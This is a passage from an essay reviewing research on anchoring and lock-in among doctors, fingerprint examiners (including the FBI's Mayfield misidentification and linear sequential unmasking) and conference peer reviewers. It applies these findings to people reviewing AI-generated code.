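The main evidence that experience increases lock-in comes from comparisons of older and younger doctors. Eva (2002), in *The Aging Physician*, describes a 1997 experiment by Cunnington and colleagues, who wrote cases that fitted two diagnoses and varied which set of features came first. They found a primacy effect, and among residents and internists it was larger in the older participants. In 2006 Eva and Cunnington reported a larger primacy effect in physicians over 60.

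Eva suggests that two abilities change in opposite directions. Recognising a disease from a few details improves with practice. In one study he reviews, doctors and students saw only a patient's picture, medical history and main complaint. Family doctors named the right disease in about 12 of 32 cases and students in about 9. Among 28 physicians with 4 to 32 years of experience, the more experienced did considerably better at the same task.

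Replacing a first idea with another may get harder with age. In an experiment outside medicine, people had to pick three of four items that shared a feature, then three that shared a different one. Older adults were as accurate as younger ones on the first answer but made more mistakes on the second. The task required no medical expertise, so that can't explain the difference. If the same decline affects doctors, older physicians will have better first ideas but more trouble abandoning the wrong ones. Even the family doctors in the picture study were wrong about 20 times in 32, so they needed to be able to abandon wrong ideas as well as form good ones.

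Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, list several things that change together over a medical career. Memory and mental speed may decline, training becomes less recent, standards of care change, doctors see more patients, and some narrow their practice to a specialty. Caddick and colleagues say these factors are so closely correlated that researchers usually can't separate them. A physician over 60 in 2006 had probably trained around 1970, when medical schools taught different medicine, and that alone could affect how he read a case.

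The order tests also produced effects in opposite directions. Cunnington's doctors gave more weight to what came first, while those in the experiment by Chapman and colleagues gave more to what came last, whatever their experience. Different materials may partly explain this. Cunnington and colleagues rearranged whole sets of features, whereas Chapman and colleagues moved one alarming fact, a history of lung cancer, which might stand out most when doctors read it last.

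The age results are probably of limited relevance to most reviewers of AI work. A programmer with fifteen years on billing systems may be 40. She has the expertise of a senior doctor without the decline that Eva describes, so a primacy effect in physicians over 60 is weak evidence that she would show one.

### A bias or missing knowledge

One way around the problem of age is to compare doctors of similar seniority who differ in what they know. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, tested 68 Dutch residents on their knowledge of findings that distinguish between similar-looking diseases. A week later the residents diagnosed six cases of those diseases, three of which contained an early distraction.

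Residents who scored higher on the knowledge test gave the distracting diagnosis less often than those who scored lower. The two groups performed about equally well on cases without a distraction, so the higher scorers' advantage appeared only on the misleading cases. They didn't take longer over those cases or feel less confident about them. Their knowledge seems to have mattered more than how long they deliberated.

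These residents spent more time on cases with a distraction, while Al Essa's students spent less. The students had been told to hurry, which may explain the difference. The residents may also have known enough to notice that the findings didn't fit together. Either way, reading time doesn't reliably show whether someone has fallen for a misleading clue.

A second experiment, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, tested the influence of a recent case instead of an early clue. Researchers first showed 62 residents cases of certain diseases, then gave them four similar-looking cases of other diseases. Residents with more knowledge wrongly diagnosed a disease they had seen earlier in an average of 0.35 of the four cases, compared with 0.97 for those with less knowledge.

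Residents who know more may differ in other ways too, such as being more careful. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* addressed this by trying to create the difference in knowledge. In the study, 91 Brazilian residents practised comparing the possible causes of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, and a week later the researchers tried to bias them. Al Essa and colleagues cite this work among their evidence that bias has no effect on doctors who know enough about the diseases in question. That claim is too strong, because the knowledgeable residents in the 62-person study still gave some biased answers.

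The opposing view is that doctors often have the knowledge but fail to use it. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, cite reviews that attribute diagnostic errors to premature closure and related biases more often than to gaps in knowledge. But much of the research on such errors examines cases that had already gone wrong, and Meyer and colleagues warn that this invites hindsight bias. An early diagnosis that seemed reasonable at the time can look careless to an investigator who knows the correct one.

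Experts also often disagree about which bias a case shows. Martínez and Martínez cite an experiment on this point and conclude that researchers need sharper definitions and better experiments. Norman cites the same experiment but treats the disagreement as a reason to doubt the whole approach, and adds that there is little evidence that teaching doctors about biases reduces their errors.

The simulator trial offers more direct evidence that students didn't use what they knew. Before the exercise, Meyer and colleagues asked the students to list the typical symptoms of a heart attack. Students who listed the character of the pain and its spread to other parts of the body were no more likely than other students to ask the patient about them, even though those questions best predicted a correct diagnosis. A supporter of the knowledge explanation could reply that listing the symptoms of a heart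 attack is easier than knowing which ones distinguish it from an embolism.

A doctor's first idea also affects which questions they ask. Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues, in *The Role of Physicians’ First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, had 90 British family doctors think aloud during simulated consultations. When doctors mentioned cancer before asking any questions, they included it in their diagnosis 62% of the time, compared with 25% when they didn't. Their questions partly explained this link, because doctors who had thought of cancer asked more about its symptoms. But the study didn't assign first impressions at random, so better diagnosticians may have been more likely both to think of cancer and to diagnose it.

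Some of these patients came back weeks later with new symptoms and no improvement. The doctors were not significantly more likely to diagnose cancer at the second visit, but appropriate referrals rose from 33% to 57% of consultations. So some doctors acted on the new evidence without changing their diagnosis.

Doctors who give up a wrong first idea may still miss the right diagnosis. Sibbald and Cavalcanti (2011), in *The biasing effect of clinical history on physical examination diagnostic accuracy*, gave 180 residents a short patient history and then had them examine a simulated heart. When the heart matched the history, 75% made the right diagnosis. When it had unexpected findings that pointed to another disease, 31% did. When it merely lacked the findings that the history had led them to expect, only 2% did. Of the 115 residents who failed, only a third kept their original wrong diagnosis.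 The others had dropped it or never settled on it.

Bayes' rule helps to distinguish bias from lack of knowledge. A student who doesn't know that spider-shaped blood vessels suggest liver disease will treat them as uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. He will keep his cancer diagnosis and look locked in, although he has correctly weighed everything he understands. A biased doctor knows what a finding is worth but gives it less weight when it counts against the diagnosis he favours. Nurek and colleagues found this bias in practising doctors by comparing their ratings with those the same doctors gave when they had no favoured diagnosis. Both causes are therefore real, but the studies of residents suggest that differences in knowledge explain more of why one doctor is misled and another isn't.

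### More experience, better first guesses

On this evidence, experience doesn't generally make doctors cling to wrong diagnoses, though advanced age is the most likely exception. Physicians resisted a colleague's mistake far better than students did, and senior physicians gave up wrong first impressions about as often as junior ones. But Krupat's faculty members did not outperform students, so experience may not help much when the early evidence is systematically misleading.

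Experience may still affect a doctor's first idea. In the cancer study, doctors with more years in practice were less likely to mention cancer at the start. The odds fell by about 4% for each extra year, or by about a third over ten years. Kostopoulou and colleagues urge caution because they hadn't designed the study to test this. But a doctor who has seen hundreds of harmless coughs has good reason to expect another one, and may ask fewer of the questions that would reveal a serious cause.

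The programmer reviewing the refund patch knows billing systems thoroughly, but the residents' results suggest that her protection depends specifically on knowing what distinguishes a sound patch from a faulty one that looks the same. If coding models make different mistakes from her colleagues, she may not have learned this from fifteen years of reviewing their code.

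## Fingerprint examiners and the origin of blinded sequencing

Fingerprint examiners decide whether the same finger made two prints. The trace is a mark that an unknown person left at a crime scene, often smudged or incomplete, and the reference print is a cleaner impression from a known person. The doctors in the previous experiments got misleading clues from a patient's history or a colleague, but a fingerprint examiner can get one from the reference print, the evidence she most needs to see.

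In 2004, three experienced FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack to the wrong man. Their mistake helped persuade the FBI to adopt a form of blinded sequencing, which means withholding information that could bias reviewers until they have recorded a judgment of the item itself.

### The wrong man in the Madrid bombing

Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and circulated images of the fingerprints on the bag. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed what the FBI did with one of these prints, in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

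Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked four ridge endings and three places where a ridge split in two on the trace so that a computer could search for similar prints. The FBI's databases covered more than 47 million people, and the search of its criminal file produced a list of 20 candidates. The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager. Green saw only an identification number. He compared the two images side by side, decided that they matched, and stopped comparing the trace with the others on the list, as was normal in his unit.

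Stopping there didn't cause the error, though it looks like premature closure. The finger belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints were not in the database, so every candidate on the list was wrong. The computer had found an unusually similar print from someone else, which is more likely in a larger database. Suppose only one person in ten million has a print this similar to the trace by chance. If detectives already suspect someone and his print is that similar, coincidence is a poor explanation. But a search of 47 million people should turn up about five such coincidences. The prints are equally similar in both cases, but a man picked out only by a computer was much less likely to be the source before the prints were compared.

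Ten features of the trace did appear in roughly the same arrangement on both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. But Green charted 15 similarities with Mayfield's print, and the other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger.

Green also changed some of the features he had first marked. After seeing Mayfield's print, he reinterpreted three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and moved another ending over by one ridge. All five changes made the trace fit Mayfield's print better. Daoud's prints later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five. Green told the investigators that he routinely ignored his original marks once he started comparing.

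The Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. It is a form of confirmation bias, but unlike the chess players, who overlooked an available move, Green saw features that weren't there.

Green and his unit chief, Michael Wieners, also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", although they appeared in only one of the available impressions of Mayfield's finger. When similar details didn't fit, the examiners seem to have dismissed them as distortion.

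The upper left part of the trace didn't match Mayfield's finger, and under FBI rules a single unexplained difference rules out a match. Green attributed the mismatch to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap, and the pressure was the same on both sides. Wieners said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", yet he accepted Green's explanation. The investigators found that a separate touch would have required an extraordinary set of coincidences. They found the explanations for several other differences individually plausible, but too numerous to support a secure identification.

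### How the mistake survived checking

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew that a colleague had already declared a match and confirmed it. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other doubted that the upper left part was a separate touch, but he also ran out of time and may have mentioned his concerns only in passing. Because neither reached a verdict, the official result did not include them.

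On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Green and Wieners re-examined the trace and kept their verdict. Two days later an FBI agent wrote that the laboratory was "absolutely confident", although its examiners did not yet know why the Spanish disagreed. One of the Spanish objections concerned the upper left part of the trace, which had bothered Wieners from the start. He flew to Madrid and explained the differences away one by one. Afterwards, according to a prosecutor's notes, he said that the Spanish examiners' failure to consider the tiny details reflected a lower level of expertise.

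The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A fingerprint expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI on 19 May, just as the Spanish police identified Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day. The FBI laboratory examined Daoud's prints and at first declared that the trace had no value for identification. It withdrew its match with Mayfield on 24 May and in July named Daoud as the source.

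The FBI examiners' response to the Spanish report is the clearest example of lock-in in this case. A competent laboratory's disagreement should have lowered their confidence, even if it didn't reverse their verdict. But the profession required examiners to be 100% certain before declaring a match. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is certain can never change her mind, because no finite likelihood ratio can reduce infinite odds. The examiners had put themselves in the same position as the overconfident expert in the patch example, but with even more confidence.

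When the examiners declared the match, they didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they had learned both facts by mid-April. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical of a match to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that this information contributed to the failure to reconsider, but that the main causes were the similarity of the prints and overconfidence in the laboratory's skill.

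The investigators found no compelling evidence that knowing the first verdict had swayed Massey. They noted that the court's expert reached the same conclusion with no colleague to please. But the court had asked the expert to review the FBI's identification, so he too knew the answer he was checking, which makes his agreement less informative. Knowing a colleague's conclusion doesn't make agreement inevitable, however, since the Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's verdict and rejected it.

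### Testing examiners on their own old cases

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Mayfield case to test other examiners. They recruited five, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the following year. A colleague gave each examiner a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. In fact, each pair came from the examiner's own casework, and the examiner had declared it a match about five years earlier. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background story.

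Only one of the five examiners called the prints a match again. Three said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

Examiners do sometimes contradict themselves without any new context. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research that puts the rate at about 10%. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing, the probability that at least four would do so is:

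5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0005

That is about 1 in 2,000, so the story almost certainly made a difference, but a sample of five people is too small to show how large the difference would be for examiners in general.

The story was also about as strong as it could be, because a colleague had told the examiners as an established fact that the prints came from different people. Norman's objection to the medical experiments applies here too, since anyone who believed the colleague should have concluded that the prints didn't match. But a court wants the examiner's opinion of the prints alone, to combine with the other evidence. If that opinion already reflects the other evidence, the court counts that evidence twice.

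The experiment shows that, before lock-in, outside information can give an examiner a first verdict on an item they haven't yet studied. These examiners didn't recognise their old verdicts as their own and were not locked in to them.

Weaker hints have weaker effects. In a second experiment that year, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each from their old cases. Half the pairs came with a misleading hint, for example that the suspect had confessed, and the examiners changed their verdict on 4 of those 24 pairs (17%), not far above the usual rate of inconsistency. An experiment published in 2009 found that context could make experts more careful. Fingerprint specialists who received a report or a famous examiner's conclusions along with the prints gave fewer definite conclusions and made fewer errors than those who received the prints alone. Context affected laypeople more strongly.

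Examiners also seem to be influenced more by a colleague's caution than by a colleague's confidence. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* reports an experiment on how examiners decide whether a trace is clear enough to use. They were more likely to call a trace unsuitable if they knew that another examiner had done so, but hearing that someone had called it suitable made no such difference. The effects were weaker among certified examiners. Massey's agreement with Green may therefore not be typical of what happens when one examiner hears another's opinion, at least at this early stage.

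Context can also change how much evidence an expert finds. In 2021 Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror asked 53 digital forensic examiners, who search computers for evidence, to analyse the same file, but gave them different background stories. Those whose story suggested the suspect was innocent found the fewest traces of evidence. Even examiners who read the same story often disagreed. Code review is more like this work than like fingerprint comparison, because the reviewer has to find faults before she can weigh them. If she expects a clean patch, she may find fewer bugs.

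### Experts checking a computer's suggestions

Green was checking a machine's output when he worked through the list of candidates. An experiment published in 2012 tested how well examiners do this. The researchers inserted 3,680 computer-generated candidate lists, totaling 55,200 comparisons, into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists contained the matching print, and the researchers varied its position.

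The position of the matching print affected the examiners' decisions. When they wrongly declared a match, they tended to choose a print near the top of the list, sometimes even when the correct one was further down. This is close to a test of order effects, and the examiners had no reason to behave unusually because they were doing their ordinary work.

Favouring the top of the list can be rational, since the computer usually puts the correct print there. Following an AI system that one believes to be accurate can be rational for the same reason. But the examiners' preference for the top looks more like habit than calculation, because the scores that the computer gave the matching prints didn't affect them. If they had been using the computer's output as evidence, they should have paid attention to the scores, which show how much better one candidate is than the next.

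In other settings the scores do matter. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, published in August 2025, describes a simulation in which participants compared a criminal's face with three candidates that a computer had supposedly found and scored for similarity. Participants thought candidates with higher scores looked more like the criminal. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, so the scores influenced which face people favoured. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one of them as the criminal. Some would presumably have picked a face without the scores, so the 74% doesn't show how many errors the scores caused.

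Fingerprint examiners did much better in blind tests at a working laboratory, where colleagues slipped test prints into real casework. CSAFE, a US research centre on forensic statistics, reports that the examiners made no false identifications. However, they found no match for 41% of the test prints, although the right person was always in the database. The computer search had returned the correct candidate in only two of these cases, and the examiner missed it both times.

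The others occurred because the search left out the right candidate, so examining the list more carefully would not have corrected them. The programmer has a similar problem if a coding model's patch doesn't handle invoices with a value of zero. She can read every line of the patch carefully and still not notice that the code for that case is missing.

### Linear sequential unmasking

In 2008 a group of forensic scientists proposed sequential unmasking for DNA analysis. The analyst examined the crime-scene sample and recorded its features before seeing a suspect's profile. She could revise her analysis freely afterwards, provided that she recorded the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) argued that this wasn't strict enough, because recording a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. They proposed linear sequential unmasking, which adds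 a confidence rating and limits what the examiner may change later.

The table compares the procedure with what happened in the Mayfield case.

| Stage | Linear sequential unmasking | The Mayfield examination |
|---|---|---|
| Trace alone | Examine it and record the features | Green marked seven features for the computer search |
| Confidence | Rate how certain each judgment is | No rule required a rating |
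| Reference print | See it only after recording the analysis | Green saw it next, and set his original marks aside |
| Changes | Record them and keep within set limits | Green reinterpreted five of the seven features without having to justify it |
| Extra check | Consider a blind review if a confident judgment changes | The verifier knew the first verdict |

Dror and colleagues suggest several possible limits. A laboratory could cap the number or proportion of changes, or let examiners add features but not remove any. Or it could base the limit on the examiner's confidence in each feature. She could revise a feature she had marked as doubtful fairly freely, while a change to one she had marked as certain would trigger a blind review by someone else, or be forbidden. Many doubtful marks on a trace would also be a reason to have several examiners analyse it independently before anyone saw a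 suspect's print.

This remedy deliberately makes a first judgment harder to change. It protects the examiner's view of the trace from the influence of the reference print, but it also risks locking in her early mistakes. Whether the protection is worth that risk depends on whether first analyses are usually better than revised ones. In Green's case, the first analysis was right about four of the five features he changed, so a complete ban on changes would have preserved four correct readings and one error. Dror and colleagues accept that a reference print can alert an examiner to something she missed, so they propose limiting changes rather than banning them.

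The procedure requires a trace and something to compare it with. Many expert judgments don't involve such a comparison, so in 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version that applies to any set of information. It excludes irrelevant information and ranks the rest so that the expert starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

*Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) says that a forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before learning anything else about the case. *Operation makalu air crash* applies the criteria to identifying crash victims from their teeth. A photograph or video of the teeth is often more objective than a written dental chart, so it should come first. Asking relatives whether the dead person had a particular tooth removed is strongly biasing. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), Dror recommends that detectives watch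 camera footage before they read what witnesses said.

The criteria can conflict. An examiner needs the reference print to do her task, which is a reason to show it early, but the print is also highly biasing, which is a reason to show it late. Someone also has to read the information to rank it, and an examiner who does this herself sees what the procedure was supposed to delay. Some laboratories therefore use a case manager, who sees everything and decides what to pass on. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) designed a worksheet to help laboratories apply the criteria, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) promotes the worksheet along with training materials.

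### Whether the procedure prevents errors

There is much more evidence that context influences forensic experts than that this procedure makes them more accurate. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Those studies are good reason to look for a remedy, but any remedy has to be tested separately. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* describes the expanded procedure as based on "empirically verified principles", which is a weaker claim than that laboratories using it make fewer mistakes.

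The largest relevant data set comes from Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*. They gave 170 working examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software made examiners mark the trace before it displayed the reference print, then let them change their markup without limit and recorded every change.

Every examiner revised some marks. In 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match, they had added or deleted features after seeing the reference print. Most of these changes can't have led to false matches, because only one false match occurred in the study. Some may still have been biased, since an examiner can invent a feature and still identify the right finger. But examiners also look longer and more closely at a trace once they have found a possible match, and may notice real features they had missed.

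The changes were extreme in the one false match, where the examiner added almost all the supposedly matching features only after seeing the reference print. Looking at the trace first didn't prevent the error, but it left a record that could have exposed the problem. Flagging every change would be useless, because nearly every correct match would be flagged too. A laboratory would have to flag only large changes, and one false match is far too little evidence for deciding how large.

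Ulery and colleagues also found signs that recording features affects the verdict. Examiners sometimes judged that a trace was good enough to rule a person out but not to identify anyone. When they then saw a print from the finger that had left the trace, they declared a match in 26% of cases. In the team's earlier research, which didn't require examiners to mark features, the figure was 1.8%. The two studies differed in other ways, so the marking may not be responsible. Either way, these examiners had recorded a first verdict and still often changed it, so writing down a judgment doesn't necessarily lock people in to it.

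The study had no group that worked in the usual way, and therefore can't show whether the forced order reduced errors. A trial with such a group would be difficult because false matches are so rare. The number of comparisons needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates without and with the procedure, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If examiners wrongly match 1 in 1,000 pairs from different fingers and the procedure halves that rate, each group would have to judge about 47,000 such pairs. If the pairs were chosen to be as confusing as Mayfield's and Daoud's, the error rate might be 10%, and about 430 pairs per group would be enough to detect a halving. The second design is practical, but it would test the procedure only on the hardest cases. It should also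 count missed matches, since an examiner who isn't allowed to revise her analysis could fail to recognise the right person.

The FBI adopted the basic idea without waiting for such a trial. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), a follow-up by the inspector general, reports that FBI examiners must now complete and record their analysis of a trace before they look at any known print. It attributes the FBI's increased emphasis on this order at least partly to the Mayfield case. The rule is a sensible precaution because it takes little extra work and directly addresses what Green did wrong, but its adoption isn't evidence that errors have fallen.

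### What the examiners objected to

At first many examiners didn't believe there was a problem. David Charlton ran a British police fingerprint laboratory and edited the Fingerprint Society's journal. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he was certain that examiners would stand by their old matches, and he urged Dror not to waste his time on the experiment they eventually published together. The society's head later wrote in the same journal that an examiner swayed by gory stories should look for a job at Disneyland. He was treating bias as a personal failing, but Green was an experienced supervisor who broke no explicit rule.

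A better objection is that comparing prints requires going back and forth. Some practitioners prefer a method in which the stages blend and the examiner can return to the trace whenever she likes. Ulery and colleagues agree that she sometimes has to work from the reference print back to the trace, because that is how she finds features that should be there but aren't. Linear sequential unmasking lets her do this but restricts changes to her original analysis. The dispute is therefore about how strict the restrictions should be, and there is little evidence to settle it.

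Examiners have also complained that some of the research uses untrained students. They have a point, because context affected laypeople more than specialists in the 2009 experiment. But the experiments on old casework and candidate lists used working examiners and found effects in them too.

Context can also improve accuracy. In *A Biased Opinion*, participants compared fingerprints after reading a made-up DNA result. When the comparisons were hard, a misleading result made participants less accurate where they had been doing well, and a correct result made them more accurate where they had been struggling. An examiner who wants to get as many answers right as possible might therefore want to know the DNA result. The objection is again that the court would count the DNA evidence twice, which is convincing as long as someone other than the examiner combines the evidence.

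If one programmer's approval decides whether a patch ships in a code review, she has no reason to ignore relevant information permanently, and only its timing matters. She could first write down what a refund should do when an invoice is zero, then read the patch and record her opinion, and only then open the model's explanation or another reviewer's comments. The same principle supports hiding whether a proof came from an AI, or having a doctor record a reading before seeing an AI's advice.

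Dror helped run several of the best-known context experiments, design both versions of the procedure, and write the worksheet. The field would benefit from a trial by researchers with less of a stake in the result.

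## Researchers asked to re-score a paper after a correction

At most large computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, the authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores. Most scores stay the same, which frustrates authors. Liu and colleagues quote a chair of a 2013 conference who called the rebuttal phase "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors". Reviewers may be anchoring on their first scores. The randomized trial by Liu and colleagues is the cleanest test of whether expert reviewers do this.

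### A figure stuck on its first frame

Real rebuttals are poor material for testing lock-in. When a reviewer keeps a low score, the rebuttal may have been weak. A control group is also hard to find, because a rebuttal makes sense only alongside the review it answers, and anyone who reads that review learns what the reviewer thought.

Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by using an invented paper and a fake technical fault. The paper described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites, and its main result appeared in an animated figure. The 108 reviewers came from nine US universities. Nearly all were PhD students, and each had published in a computer science field in the previous five years. They reviewed the paper during half-hour video calls and were told the study was about new media in research papers.

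Half of the researchers, the control group, saw a working animation in which a measure of performance rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The correction group saw it frozen on its first frame, where the measure rose only to 2.23. When the correction group reached a question about animated figures, they answered that they hadn't seen any. The experimenter pretended to be confused, secretly repaired the webpage, asked them to reload it, and invited them to edit their reviews.

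Reviewers were randomly assigned to the two groups, and both groups had seen the same paper by the end, so the control group's scores show how the correction group would have scored it without an earlier score to revise. If reviewers anchor on their first scores, the correction group's revised scores should be lower than the control group's.

Blaming the error on a technical fault ruled out another explanation for lower scores. If the authors had caused the error, reviewers could reasonably have scored the paper lower for carelessness, which would have looked like anchoring.

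### The gap before and after

The trial's measure of effect size, A, compares every control score with every score from the correction group:

A = (pairs where the control score is higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A is the chance that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the correction group, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference. The evaluation score in the table rates how well the paper's evidence supports its conclusions, and the figure should affect this score most.

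| Score | Control average | Correction group average | A | 95% interval for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10), before the correction | 6.04 | 5.52 | 0.59 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Overall, after | 6.04 | 5.91 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.61 |
| Evaluation (1–4), before | 2.35 | 1.91 | 0.64 | 0.54–0.73 |
| Evaluation, after | 2.35 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.38–0.59 |

After the correction, the gap in evaluation scores disappeared and the gap in overall scores shrank by three-quarters. Yet only 15 of the 54 reviewers in the correction group changed their overall score. Nine raised it by one point and six by two, a total of 21 points, and 28 would have closed the gap. Closing it would have taken an average increase of only about half a point per reviewer, and reviewers could give only whole numbers, so most of them could keep their score without the group falling far short.

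### How much the trial can rule out

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring, but for the overall score that is a weak result. They expected to be able to detect a difference of 0.25 points. With the variances they actually observed, 2.53 for the revised scores and 2.00 for the control scores, the standard formula gives a much larger figure:

smallest detectable difference = 2.49 × √[(2.53 + 2.00) ÷ 54] ≈ 0.72

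Multiplying the standard error by 2.49 gives the smallest effect that a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting. That effect is larger than the whole initial gap of 0.52 points. Even if every reviewer had refused to change their overall score, the trial would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it.

The evaluation scores are more informative. After the correction, the interval for A ends at 0.59, below the initial estimate of 0.64, so reviewers probably did not ignore the new figure. However, Liu and colleagues preregistered only the overall score. They had a good reason to add the evaluation score, since they had designed the figure to affect it, but the result deserves somewhat less trust than if they had planned the test in advance.

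Matching averages can also hide differences between people. Someone who watches a weak result become a strong one may be more impressed than someone who saw only the strong one. If some reviewers overreacted in this way, their scores could have cancelled out the scores of others who were locked in.

Reviewers could also respond to the correction without admitting a mistake of their own. If the programmer approved the refund patch because a glitch had kept its failing test from running, she can withdraw her approval without embarrassment. If she had instead misread the third function, she would have to admit it, perhaps in front of the colleague who pointed it out. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of social pressure, and they acknowledge that it may cause anchoring at real conferences.

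Reviewers may also have raised their scores merely because the experimenter invited them to. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence against this. In its experiments on grant reviewing, a control group of fewer than 40 evaluators saw only their own scores again and could revise them, but none did.

The trial provides little evidence about whether expertise increases lock-in, because it had no novices. Reviewers in at least their fourth year of doctoral study ended 0.26 points below their control group, and more junior reviewers ended 0.04 below theirs. Reviewers who felt confident matched their control group exactly, while unconfident ones ended about half a point below theirs, the opposite of what we would expect if more confident reviewers were more stubborn. But there were only 13 unconfident reviewers in each group, and Liu and colleagues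 treat these comparisons only as leads for future research. The participants also came from many branches of computer science, so few can have been experts on the paper's subject. Several said they lacked the context to judge whether its result was important.

### Why most conference scores stay put

Real conferences have far more data but no control group. Liu and colleagues collected the older figures in the table below. The others come from *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) and *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026). NeurIPS and ICLR are machine learning conferences, while ACL and EMNLP cover language processing.

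| Conference | Reviews whose overall score changed |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% |
| ACL 2018 | 13% |
| ICLR 2024 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 25% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 30% |

Conferences use different scales, so the table doesn't establish a trend. But *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that score changes became more common at ICLR while its scale stayed the same. Among papers that reached a decision, 19% of scores changed in 2023 and 31% in 2025.

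It would be hasty to infer from the rarity of score changes after rebuttals that reviewers are locked in, or that rebuttals may not be very useful, as *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) concludes. In Liu's trial, 72% of reviewers kept their overall score after a correction that deliberately transformed the paper's main result, and their group still came close to the standard. A typical rebuttal clarifies a definition or adds a small experiment, so it should change fewer scores than that correction did.

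Many reviewers who kept their scores also had nothing new to consider. By Kargaran and colleagues' counts, about a third of the ICLR 2025 reviews with unchanged scores never received a reply from the paper's authors. Among reviews that did receive a reply, about 32% of scores changed.

Other reviewers may never have engaged with the reply. The same counts imply that 42% of reviewers who joined the discussion changed their score, compared with 7% of those who stayed silent. Part of this gap must arise because reviewers who change their minds tend to say so in the discussion. But some silent reviewers may have submitted a score and never read the reply, which would be premature closure, and others may have lacked time.

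An experiment at ICLR 2025 suggests that AI feedback can increase reviewers' engagement. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the reviews for private AI feedback on vague, mistaken or rude comments. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% edited their review, compared with 9% in the control group. Reviewers selected for feedback were also more likely to change their scores after the rebuttal. The feedback sometimes pointed to passages they had overlooked, so it may have supplied evidence as well as encouragement.

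A rating scale with few options can hide a small change in a reviewer's opinion. ICLR reviewers in 2024 and 2025 could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a reviewer whose opinion of a paper rose from 3 to 3.8 could not record the change in the score.

Kargaran and colleagues found that more confident reviewers were slightly less likely to raise their scores. Because the study had no control group, these reviewers could have been locked into their early judgments or could have had good reason to keep their scores.

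### Changed scores without changed minds

When ICLR scores change, they almost always go up. Arbuzov and colleagues report that in 2025, reviewers of papers that reached a decision raised 30% of scores and lowered 1.5%. This is odd if scores are honest estimates, because a reviewer who expects to raise her score later should raise it now. Part of the explanation is innocent, since authors can improve their papers during the rebuttal period. Part is probably social. Reviewers raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews, but lowered only 5% of those at least 2.5 points above.

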